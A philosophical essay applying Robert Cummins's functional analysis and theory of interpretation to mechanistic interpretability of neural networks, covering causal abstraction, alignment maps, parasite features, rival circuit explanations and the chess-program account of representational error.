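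Kästner and Crook would say that the directions are parts, since they allow a network's components to be distributed. Weiskopf warns that if spread-out processes and properties of whole systems count as parts, it is far from clear what "mechanism" still means. Craver listed four marks of a real part: it has a stable set of properties, independent methods can detect it, people can manipulate it, and it exists under normal conditions. Weiskopf observes that a capacity can have all four. A direction in a network can also have them. The fourth mark is a useful check on interventions, because pushing a network far along some direction may produce a state that no ordinary input would.

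Cummins considered networks with distributed representations in the last chapter of his 1989 book. In these networks, unlike in an ordinary program, the computation runs over the activations of single units, while the content belongs to patterns across many units. His account of representation doesn't require the things computed over to be the things that have content. A network adds if its patterns, under an interpretation, change as addition requires, whatever each unit does. So a complete list of what the units do is not yet an analysis of adding, because no entry is about numbers, and someone must first find the patterns that represent them.

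Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which makes the sharing of neurons between capacities look less severe. If this holds widely, many neurons have no single function but make a clear contribution on each input, like a worker who fits wheels on Monday and paints doors on Tuesday. Researchers could then locate a capacity on a given input even though the same neurons serve other capacities on other inputs.

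The argument about sketches is also weaker for networks than for brains. A neuroscientist can fill in a psychologist's diagram with facts of a new kind, such as cell types, chemistry and anatomy. An artificial neuron has no anatomy apart from its connections and the sum it computes. When researchers disputed how networks add, they replaced "combine the positions" with steps such as finding a midpoint and taking an absolute value, which are also capacities. Weiskopf thought that further detail in cognitive models would likewise be functional. In a network, a mechanistic account mostly adds to a functional one by stating which numbers in the calculation carry out each step.

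Successful circuit research is therefore functional analysis together with the second stage that Cummins demanded in 1983, which is to show that the system realises the analysis. When a network's behaviour fits several methods, the evidence should come from inside the network, as the mechanistic reading holds. But that reading is mistaken if it requires a distinct part for each step, because a network can go through the steps without such parts.

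### How much four kinds of research explain

Much work in mechanistic interpretability doesn't explain a capacity. Cummins's three measures of an analysis show this: how much simpler the analysing capacities are than the capacity they explain, how much they differ from it in type, and how complex their organisation is. The table applies these measures to one recent example each of a circuit, a list of described components, a probe and a steering experiment.

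| Research | Capacity in question | Simpler? | Different in type? | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit: Lindsey and colleagues on 36 + 59 | adding two-digit numbers | yes, especially the last-digit table | partly | two parallel paths that join |
| List: Tigges and colleagues on describing neurons | none in particular | not applicable | not applicable | none in the list itself |
| Probe: Dingeto's lie detector test | recognising the right answer | no | no | none |
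| Steering: Wen and colleagues on carrying | adding long numbers | yes | partly | one link, from the carry to the digit |

The circuit does best, but its two paths are not equally explanatory. One path looks up the last digit for a 6 and a 9, which is much simpler than adding two-digit numbers and differs in kind, because it involves remembering a result rather than calculating one. The other path estimates that the sum is near 92, which is already much like adding. "Estimate the sum", like "process" in a psychologist's diagram, names a capacity that itself needs analysis. The small network of Nanda and colleagues does better on this point, because placing numbers on a dial and comparing positions are unlike addition until one sees how they fit together.

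A catalogue of neurons that briefly describes when each one fires is like a list of a factory's workers and what each responds to. It may be accurate and very useful, but it doesn't explain how the factory makes a car. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. The catalogue compresses the behaviour of each neuron, but not the behaviour of the network.

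Dingeto's method reads from a model's internal states which candidate answer it recognises as correct. Saying that the model has a state that marks the right answer doesn't explain how the model recognises that answer, because the state would have the same capacity that needs explaining. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests that an activation must pass to count as representing a property. It must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network mistake an input for one that has the property. A successful probe shows only that the activation carries the information.

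Wen and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B towards a higher or lower carry, and the effect on the digit showed that the model uses this state. A carry is also simpler than a sum of three ten-digit numbers. But this is only one step in the analysis, and most of the organisation is missing until someone finds how the model computes the carry.

These scores measure how much each kind of work explains, not how reliable it is. Researchers can correctly identify what a low-scoring probe detects and still be wrong about an elaborate circuit. The four kinds of work also depend on each other. Steering provides the independent evidence that Cummins and Weiskopf ask for, and researchers can use a catalogue of neurons to decide where to steer. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model recognises an answer may not need an analysis of how it does so.

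### Stating what a language model can do

Functional analysis begins with a capacity, and a language model poses an extreme form of the specification problem because it is hard to say what capacity it has. The model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Many words could follow "She opened the", so there is no single right answer as there is for 36 + 59. One could say that the model approximates how often each token follows each stretch of text, but nobody can write that function down except by pointing to the text.

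Rumana argues that functional analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation if tasks have standards that do not depend on the mechanism performing them. In Sternberg's experiment, which Rumana discusses, the instructions made one lever correct and the other incorrect, whatever went on inside the participants. If a task is just whatever the mechanism does, the distinction disappears. Next-token prediction does have an independent standard, because each training text contains the token that came next and the model can get it wrong. But that standard is an enormous collection of cases, which gives an analyst nothing to break into steps.

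In practice, researchers avoid the problem by choosing a narrower capacity that they can state, even if they can't state the broader capacity that contains it. The model that predicted 1995 as a journal's year was predicting a token, but it was also adding, and the rules of addition determine what the result should be.

The choice brings a risk that Cummins described in 1975. Any effect of a part will contribute to some activity or condition of the whole system. The appendix, for instance, keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. Similarly, a researcher who has found an interesting neuron can usually collect prompts on which it matters and call success on those prompts a capacity. It is safer to specify the capacity before looking for the components, and then to test the analysis on prompts that were not used to develop it.

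It also matters which system has the capacity being explained. A network only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Writing an answer takes a larger system, which selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi confine mechanistic interpretability to the network and accept that this limits what it can explain, especially where a system uses tools or several models. When Qwen3-4B writes out a long sum, the network explains each digit, but the ability to produce the whole number belongs to the larger system. Cummins's definition applies easily here, because the larger system is the containing system and the network's function in it is to supply the probabilities at each step.

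### Networks that may not decompose

A more general objection is that large networks have no analysis short enough for anyone to understand. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability as reductionist and doubted that the behaviour of such complex systems comes from mechanisms people could grasp. Reverse engineering works best on systems made of parts that have stronger interactions inside them than with each other. Engineers build cars this way to make them easier to repair, but training rewards a network for accurate outputs whether or not its parts are separate.

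*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* replies that looking for mechanisms doesn't commit researchers to treating the lowest level as the most important or most real. They can describe a network by its circuits, or by something larger, without deriving everything from single neurons. This answers the charge of reductionism, but the doubt behind it remains, because a network might have no manageable description at any level.

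Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They describe it as a conjecture without which mechanistic interpretability is intractable. They also allow that a network may rely on memorised answers or unreliable rules of thumb. There is then less of an algorithm to find. While Nanda and colleagues' small transformer still relied on memory, a full account of its successes would have been a list of about 3,800 training sums. After it learned the trigonometric method, an account with five frequencies and a few steps covered every possible sum.

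The objection mixes two ways analysis could fail. In the first, a capacity has a clear analysis, but its steps share the same neurons, as in the layer with three features. Weiskopf cites William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's observation that in many multilayer networks the sub-functions don't correspond to separate parts, and he still regards such models as explanatory. Removing parts one at a time would work badly on these networks, but functional analysis might still work. In the second, the capacity has no steps, as with a memorised table, so functional analysis fails too.

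Results from 2025 and 2026 show that large networks can be decomposed, at least in part. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition divides into two paths, and replacing a feature in one path changes the answer as the analysis predicts. Wen and colleagues' account of carrying predicts where a four-billion-parameter model will make mistakes. Tigges and colleagues found that even single neurons have concise descriptions.

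These successes concern single capacities, and arithmetic is unusually easy to specify. Nobody has produced a comparable analysis of how a model gives advice or decides to conceal something. A functional analysis explains a particular capacity, so it can succeed for addition even if nobody ever analyses the rest of the model. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the rest, nobody yet knows whether their tools missed the steps or the model has none that a person could follow.

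## Which interpretations are legitimate?

To find the steps of a method in a network, a researcher has to map the network's states onto those steps. Cummins's theory of content also depends on such a mapping, because it holds that a state represents whatever a successful interpretation assigns to it. But in *Interpretational Semantics* he admits that he can't say exactly which mappings count. If every one-to-one mapping counted, an adding machine would represent almost anything, and so would the activations of a language model.

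### An adder read as a multiplier

Suppose someone tries to read an ordinary adding machine as a multiplying machine, with the buttons keeping their usual meanings. After 2 and 2, the display shows "4", which is also their product. After 1 and 3, it shows "4" again, but the product is 3. The interpretation works only if the meaning of "4" depends on which buttons were pressed, and then the reader is working out the product from the buttons and ignoring the display.

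Cummins calls it cheating to interpret an adder as a multiplier in this way. The reader would need pencil and paper, or a real multiplying machine, to apply the interpretation, and would then have no use for the adder.

Requiring the two functions to have the same structure would exclude this case, because multiplying any number by zero gives zero, and no number behaves that way in addition. But the requirement would still allow $2\pi(x+y)$, which has the same structure as $x+y$. If every display stood for 2π times its usual value, "5" would stand for about 31.4, and the machine would count as computing $2\pi(x+y)$. Cummins objects that the machine computes only the sum, and that the factor of 2π comes from the interpretation.

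He calls the kind of interpretation he wants direct. The idea is that "the system has to do the work, not the interpretation function". He could not turn this into a definition, because each obvious rule has a way round it:

- A rule against building the function into the interpretation doesn't clearly exclude a lookup table. An adding machine is finite, so someone could list the product for every combination of buttons. Making the table requires multiplication, but using it doesn't, unless looking up an answer is itself a kind of computation.
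- A rule against ignoring the display is easy to satisfy trivially. The reader could multiply as before, but say that there is no answer whenever the display shows "5". The reader then has to check the display every time, and still does all the multiplying.
- A rule against difficult interpretations would exclude adding machines that work in base 3, where five appears as "12". Translating their numerals may be as hard for some people as adding, but they are adding machines all the same.

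The base-3 case persuaded Cummins that directness should depend on the complexity of the mapping, not on the effort of whoever uses it. Slide rules show how hard it is to say how much complexity is too much. A slide rule adds two lengths, and people multiply with it because each number sits at a distance along the scale proportional to its logarithm. An adding machine could multiply powers of two in the same way, if "2" stood for 4, "3" for 8 and "5" for 32. In both cases the mapping turns addition into multiplication, yet hardly anyone would deny that a slide rule multiplies.

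Another of Cummins's examples concerns the function being simulated (the bridge's upper span). This function is just like addition, except that its value is Richard Nixon whenever the sum is 5. An adding machine simulates it perfectly if the display "5" stands for Nixon. Cummins replies that "5" doesn't track anything that happens to Nixon, and that the function is obviously contrived. He admits he has no general account of what makes a function unfit for simulation.

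Cummins could not define direct interpretation, but he argued that it must exist because the usual explanation of how adding machines add is correct and presupposes a nontrivial notion of interpretation. This argument is reasonable for adding machines, because nobody doubts the explanation. It helps much less with a trained network, where researchers need to know whether an interpretation is direct to decide whether the explanation is correct.

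### Selecting an interpretation by its use

Cummins concluded that it adds no new constraint to say that the right interpretation is the one that fits how a larger system uses the states. He found the idea attractive, and attributes versions of it to Millikan and Fred Dretske.

A computational system uses a result when another of its processes takes that result as an input. The two processes together form a larger computation, which also needs an interpretation. This excludes some readings, but the larger computation still has alternative interpretations, just as the smaller one did. Suppose a machine feeds its last result back in as the first number of the next sum. Under the 2π reading, the "3" displayed after 1 + 2 would stand for 6π as an output but for three as an input, so the reading is inconsistent. A reading in which every number, whether input or output, stands for twice its usual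 value still works, however long the chain of additions, because doubling the inputs doubles their sum.

Millikan understands use in terms of evolutionary history instead of computation. Cummins replies that two interpretations with the same structure assign contents to the same physical states, and that selection can respond only to those states. A robot will pick up rubbish equally well whether its states stand for the positions of rubbish or for numbers related in the same way. The robot meets rubbish and never meets numbers, but Cummins argues that including its surroundings only produces a bigger system, which again has more than one interpretation.

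### Rocks and walls

Other philosophers had used loose mappings to attack the idea that computation explains the mind. Shagrir recounts two of these attacks, known as triviality arguments, in *computation implementation cognition*. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to rules. In 1992 John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor.

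For example, such a mapping can match a rock to an automaton that goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock in the sun keeps warming slightly, so over four moments it is in four different physical states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we define A as being in $r_1$ or $r_3$, and B as being in $r_2$ or $r_4$, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any sequence, including the steps of adding 2 and 3. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that the whole numbers would work as well as a rock, with each number standing for one step. Such a mapping merely lists the steps of a computation that someone has already worked out.

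Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because implementation requires more than a matching sequence of states. An automaton's rules also cover what would happen from other states and on other inputs, and nothing about the rock makes those conditionals true. Chalmers also considered automata whose states have several components. A physical system implements one only if it has a part for each component and the parts affect one another as the rules specify. Chalmers calls implementing a particular automaton a very strong constraint on a system.

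Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time any open system goes through the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on one fixed input. This may be a problem for anyone who thinks a conscious experience depends only on the computation that actually takes place, but it isn't one for Cummins, who wants to explain capacities. A rock whose states over an afternoon match the steps of computing 2 + 3 can't add, since its states would have been the same if the sum had been 2 + 4.

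### Adding interventions to the bridge

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this causal requirement precise by describing both the physical system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that determines its value from the values of others. Running a model means working out the values of all its variables. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms, for example by holding a variable at 1 whatever the rest of the model does.

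Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the low-level system, such as a network, and $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Causal abstraction requires that, for every permitted intervention $i$ on the network,

$$\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

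On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention and runs the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same place, as in Cummins's Tower Bridge, whose formula one can rewrite as

$$I(g(x)) = +(I(x)).$$

In Cummins's formula, $x$ is an input that someone gives the machine. Causal abstraction also lets the intervention $i$ change a state in the middle of the calculation. Consider a machine that adds 27 and 15 by columns. If an engineer cancels the carry and changes nothing else, the machine should display 32 instead of 42. Another machine adds by counting up and has a light that comes on exactly when column addition would need a carry. Switching off that light would not change the answer.

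*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and determines its value from that group alone. This rules out reading an adder as a multiplier, because the display alone would have to determine the product.

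### A network that compares comparisons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate constructive abstraction with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. For example, a pair of different shapes and a pair of different faces should get the answer "yes". Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons and most other animals tested have failed.

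The obvious algorithm has three comparisons. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the first pair of objects, and $A_3$ and $A_4$ the second. A variable $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and $B_2$ does the same for the second pair. The output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

Geiger and colleagues wrote down a small network by hand that implements this algorithm. Its inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, are numbers. Two neurons in the first layer together register the size of the difference between the first pair, and two others do so for the second pair. Call these differences $p = |x_1 - x_2|$ and $q = |x_3 - x_4|$. With the last two output weights taken as negative, which the task requires, the rest of the network computes

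$$y = \max\big(0,\ |p-q| - 0.99\,(p+q)\big).$$

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything higher means "no".

| Inputs | $p$ | $q$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, both pairs match |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes, both pairs differ |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |

The interpretation maps the first two neurons to $B_1$ and the second two to $B_2$. We can test this by running the network on 1, 0, 1, 0 with the values of the second two neurons replaced by those they have on 1, 1, 0, 0. Now $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, so $y$ is 0.01 and the answer changes to "no". Setting $B_2$ to 1 in the algorithm has the same effect. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, because it gives part of a network the state it would have had on another input.

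### Why trained networks need a rotation

Networks that learn this task rarely keep each comparison in its own neurons. Geiger and others trained one and could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to $B_1$ and $B_2$. They did find the algorithm after applying a rotation, which describes the same activations using different axes.

Two neurons are enough to show why this helps. Write $u$ for the first comparison and $v$ for the second, with 1 for "same" and −1 for "different", and suppose that training has produced neurons with the values

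$$n_1 = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}.$$

When $u$ is 1 and $v$ is −1, the neurons have the values 0 and −1.41. On an input where both pairs match, they have the values 1.41 and 0. Copying only the first neuron's value from the second input to the first gives 1.41 and −1.41, which corresponds to $u = 2$ and $v = 0$. Neither 2 nor 0 means "same" or "different". Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts $u$ along one axis and $v$ along the other, which makes it easy to swap $v$ alone.

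With thousands of neurons, nobody knows in advance which rotation to use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the standard solution, distributed alignment search. A computer learns a rotation that assigns a few directions to one variable of the algorithm, adjusting it until swaps along those directions produce the outputs the algorithm would. Researchers then report the share of new swaps that give the right output. The learned rotation is an alignment map, which plays the same role as Cummins's $I$.

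If a rotation is allowed, then in principle so is any other one-to-one redescription of the states. Geiger and colleagues construct a troubling case, a circuit in which one variable, $D_1$, records whether the first pair match. A second variable, $D_2$, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies $D_2$. No variable in the circuit is about the second pair alone. But if one defines $B_2$ as 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, $B_2$ always correctly records whether the second pair match, and the circuit implements the algorithm with three comparisons.

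The problem is that an intervention on $D_1$ alone can't set $B_1$ to "different", because nothing depends on $D_1$. The researcher also has to replace the mechanism of $D_2$ with one that depends only on the second pair, which builds the missing comparison into the circuit. This is the cheating that Cummins complained of, except that here the intervention does work that the system should do.

### Harding's three conditions

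Geiger, Harding and Icard also use three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a state represents a property in a given task. These conditions closely resemble the three tests that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation.

The variable $B_2$ meets all three in the original algorithm. Its value corresponds to whether the second pair are the same, and the output depends on it. If both faces in that pair are smiling and someone sets $B_2$ to "different", the variable misrepresents the faces and the algorithm gives the wrong answer.

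The weakest condition is that an internal state carry information about the property it is said to represent. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under mild assumptions, a language model's internal states contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A printed text also contains information about its grammar, but nobody would conclude that the ink represents grammatical number. The condition that the network use the information rules out the most interpretations.

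Critics have questioned the other parts of the proposal. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account shouldn't tie representation to a particular task. It adds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation needn't mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the third condition redundant for its purposes.

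Even together, the three conditions don't select an interpretation. Geiger and colleagues point out that the redefined variables in their troubling circuit also meet them, given the complicated interventions. Harding's conditions are useful for checking whether a given state is a representation, but applying them requires a legitimate way to pick out states in the first place.

### Any network, any algorithm

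Allowing every alignment map has drastic consequences. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
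- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, with its parts in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof depends on a very powerful map. Each input produces different activations, so the map can recover the input from them and assign the value that the algorithm's variable would have. When a researcher changes that value, the map converts the new value into activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore contains the algorithm, just as Cummins's cheating reader did the multiplication.

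The researchers first used the task with two pairs to test whether a computer could learn such maps. With rotations, the comparisons became much harder to find in the third layer of a small network. With more flexible, non-linear maps, the researchers found them almost perfectly in every layer. These maps also succeeded on over 80% of swaps in an untrained network with random weights, although the task has only two possible answers.

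The other test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses a name. Sutter and colleagues tried this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, but non-linear maps still aligned them with the algorithm. The largest began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a powerful enough map aligned the model with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when its weights were still random.

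These experiments are more worrying than the theorem because they succeed even without its last assumption. A network that can't do the task has no method of doing it, so the method attributed to it must have come from the map.

Geiger and colleagues read the theorem more positively. They suggest that it provides a recipe for controlling any successful network in terms that people understand, and on one influential view, good causal explanations are those that allow control. They are even inclined to say that causal abstraction under some redescription is sufficient for implementing an algorithm. This seems too generous, because someone could also control a network by running the algorithm on a separate computer and forcing the network to give the computer's answers. This would control the network well but explain nothing about how it gets its own answers.

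### Forty-five thousand explanations

There can be many rival explanations even without powerful maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

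The researchers first looked for parts of the network that gave the right answers with everything else removed. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions matched them perfectly. They found 159, including matches for both algorithms.

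Larger networks allowed more explanations. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once allowed fewer, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers could not fully search a large network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

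*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that more than one alignment map can connect the same network to the same algorithm. Some of these alternatives may be harmless, like the doubled numbers in an adding machine. Others imply different intermediate steps, so a researcher who wants to know how the network works has to choose between them.

### Linear maps and parasite features

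Researchers most often restrict alignment maps to linear ones, which include rotations. A linear map can turn, stretch and combine directions but can't act as an arbitrary lookup table. Linear maps should also suit neural networks, because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and so can easily extract information that lies along a direction. In the experiment with names, linear maps became more successful roughly as the largest model improved at the task, whereas the most powerful map succeeded from the start.

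But some networks represent things nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by giving each position a different order of magnitude. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. The circles on which models place numbers are only a mild exception to linearity, because a linear map can find the plane containing each circle, even though the angle around it is not linear.

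The more serious objection is that linear maps can also produce false features. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens when a map joins two unrelated directions. One direction distinguishes the inputs and the other changes the output, but the network doesn't use the first to control the second.

Their example is a model that supposedly uses the gender of a subject to decide whether the verb should be singular or plural. No competent model of English does this. But suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. The second makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive, and it is −0.5 for both words. Suppose also that a researcher takes the diagonal between the two axes to be the gender feature. Moving "man" along the diagonal until its position there matches that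 of "woman" adds 1 to both numbers. The second becomes 0.5, and the verb becomes plural. This is the result the false theory predicts, although gender has no effect on verbs in this model.

The researchers proved that linear maps can create such features whenever the two directions separate the cases clearly enough, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They then found the false link between gender and verbs in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions.

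They also examined a feature that researchers had taken seriously, a carry in Llama3.1-8B's addition of two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 is 91 and involves a carry, while 18 + 11 does not. Giving the first sum the second's carry state should lower its answer to 81. They could not find a carry that worked this way using rotations, but they could using the slightly more flexible maps. In the two dimensions these maps identified, though, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction added or subtracted 10. Deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the supposed carry plays little part in ordinary addition, though it doesn't prove that the model never uses these dimensions, because models can sometimes make up for a deleted part.

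An intervention shows that a state can control an output. To show that it normally does, researchers need evidence from the network's undisturbed behaviour, or from what the network can no longer do without that state. Wen and colleagues' account of carrying in Qwen3-4B has such evidence, because the account also predicts where the model makes mistakes without intervention. A parasite feature would lack this support.

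### Simplicity

Another proposal is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt this would settle much, because many of their competing explanations were about equally simple, and it would be odd to reject a quite different account of a network because it needed one more neuron. Networks also need not use the simplest method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding shows.

Cummins had in mind the simplicity of the mapping, not of the algorithm. It is hard to say how simple the mapping must be. Researchers who work with probes have argued about this for years, since a powerful probe may learn a task itself instead of finding information that the network uses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects artificial limits on probes, because a better probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present. That is right for measuring information,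 but it doesn't help with interpretation, because an alignment map that learns the whole task reveals nothing about how the network does it.

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* suggests borrowing the computer science concept of a reduction, which translates one problem into another using limited computation. A mapping would then be trivial if constructing it required doing the whole computation. This test works well for Putnam's rock and for any demanding task, but less well for easy tasks such as addition, where even reading a base-3 numeral may take as much work as doing the sum.

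### Success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on whether an interpretation keeps working in new cases. If a child uses the three-comparison algorithm to compare two pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. An interpretation that fits only the examples used to find it gives no basis for predicting how the child will do with arrows.

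This test exposes some of the bad maps. Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear map using one set of names, and it failed on different names, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. But in other experiments, their maps worked on unseen examples of the same kind as the training examples, including in networks with random weights. So the test needs inputs that differ from the training examples in a relevant way.

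Good interpretations can also predict a model's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which internal variables, found using linear maps, helped predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two others might be given the price in Turkish lira instead. Such predictions are valuable because the model's behaviour can show that they are wrong.

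But an interpretation may work on every input and still leave most of the computation to the person using it. Someone who works out products from the buttons pressed on an adding machine will be right about every new pair of numbers. The 2π reading also works for every sum, and the Nixon reading always fits its peculiar function. Success on new inputs is good evidence against memorisation, but it can't make an interpretation direct.

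### A workable test of directness

Linearity could define legitimate interpretation for one family of systems, if there were independent reason to think they use only linear representations. It would still admit parasite features, and it would not cover adding machines. Simplicity of the mapping comes closest to Cummins's idea, but any absolute limit on the mapping's complexity would be arbitrary.

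A more promising approach is to compare what the mapping achieves with and without the system's computation. An interpretation is direct to the extent that its success depends on that computation. Researchers can check this by fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the map succeeds there too, its success comes from the map itself rather than from what the trained network learned. Sutter and colleagues mention similar controls for probes, which measure how much a probe can memorise by itself. A second check is to remove the interpreted states from the trained network, which should impair the capacity if the network uses them.

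The non-linear maps fail the comparison with random networks, and the supposed carry in Llama3.1-8B does badly when tested by deletion. The trigonometric reading of Nanda and colleagues' small network does much better, because the mechanism appeared only during training and removing parts of it made the network perform worse.

Directness in this sense is a matter of degree, like s-representation. The definition is incomplete, because someone has to choose which maps to compare and how much damage counts. It also doesn't distinguish between interpretations that leave the system the same work to do. An adding machine does the same work whether its reader takes the numbers as shown, doubles each one, or writes "Nixon" wherever the display shows "5".

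## Content, target and error

Even when an interpretation passes every test of directness, it can be unclear whether the system has made a mistake. On Cummins's 1989 theory, one could describe the faulty adder either as adding badly or as perfectly computing a slightly different function. By 1996 he wanted a firmer notion of error.

Philosophers usually explain first what makes a state represent something, and then struggle to explain error. Causal theories, for example, face the disjunction problem: if a shrew can cause a "mouse" representation, the representation seems to mean "mouse or shrew", and so applying it to a shrew is not an error. Cummins found the proposed solutions unconvincing ("I'm tired of the disjunction problem"). He first worked out what error is, and then asked what content must be like for error to be possible.

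### The chess machine

His main example is a chess program in an endgame. The program has a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone black king, and it stores each position as a table with an entry for every square. In the current position, P1, the black king is at row 1, column 7, beside a corner. A subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD predicts that it will move into the corner. White's pieces would then cover every square around it, and if they stayed put, Black would have no legal move and the game would be a draw by stalemate. So LOOK-AHEAD evaluates moving the white king back one square, which would let the black king out of the corner again.

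To evaluate this sequence of moves, which Cummins calls M, the program needs a table of the resulting position, P2. In P2 the black king is at row 2, column 8, the white king is at row 4, column 6, and the bishop and knight have not moved. But the program builds a table of another position, P3, a stalemate. It therefore evaluates M as leading to a draw and rejects the king move.

LOOK-AHEAD worked correctly from the table it had, and the table accurately represents P3. The error is that the program used the table to represent P2.

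### Targets and intenders

Cummins calls P2 the target of the table on this occasion and P3 its content. The target is what the system is using the representation to represent, and the content is what the representation actually represents. Applying a representation $r$ to a target $t$ is correct if $r$ represents $t$, and an error otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses Cummins's term "target" when discussing someone who mistakes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat. The newspaper is the target, and the content is a cat.

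According to Cummins, intenders determine the target. An intender is a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing. A chess program, for example, might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and its other routines treat whatever table is stored there as the current position. The program's design makes the current position the target, and the game determines which position that is. "Intend" is a technical term here, and a system can have intenders without conscious intentions.

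The target is what the system's design assumes a representation will represent, which need not be what would make the system succeed. A chess program might reject a bad move only because it misrepresented the move's consequences. An accurate representation might have led to a worse result, but the inaccurate one was still an error.

In the example, the program in effect believes that the position after M is P3, but none of its data structures has that content. It has only a table representing a board, stored in a place where the program treats any table as the position after M. If it stored the same table under CURRENT_POSITION, it would in effect believe something else. A researcher who searched the program's memory for a state meaning "the position after M is P3" would not find one, because what the program believes depends partly on where it stores the table.

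This makes error different from falsehood. Cummins imagines a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and also that this is true of pronounceable non-words as well as words. The student remembers only the first statement. When an exam asks which statement best describes the effect, the student picks that one and gets the question wrong, although the statement is true. Conversely, someone who supposes something false for the sake of argument needs to represent that falsehood, and representing a truth instead would be an error.

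### Why use cannot fix content

The distinction gives Cummins an argument against a whole family of theories, those on which a representation means what it does because of how a system uses it. The argument has three premises:

1. An error is a mismatch between a representation's content and its target.
2. A mismatch is possible only if content and target can vary independently.
3. To use a representation is to apply it to a target, so use fixes the target.

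Use therefore can't also fix the content. If it did, the content would always match the target.

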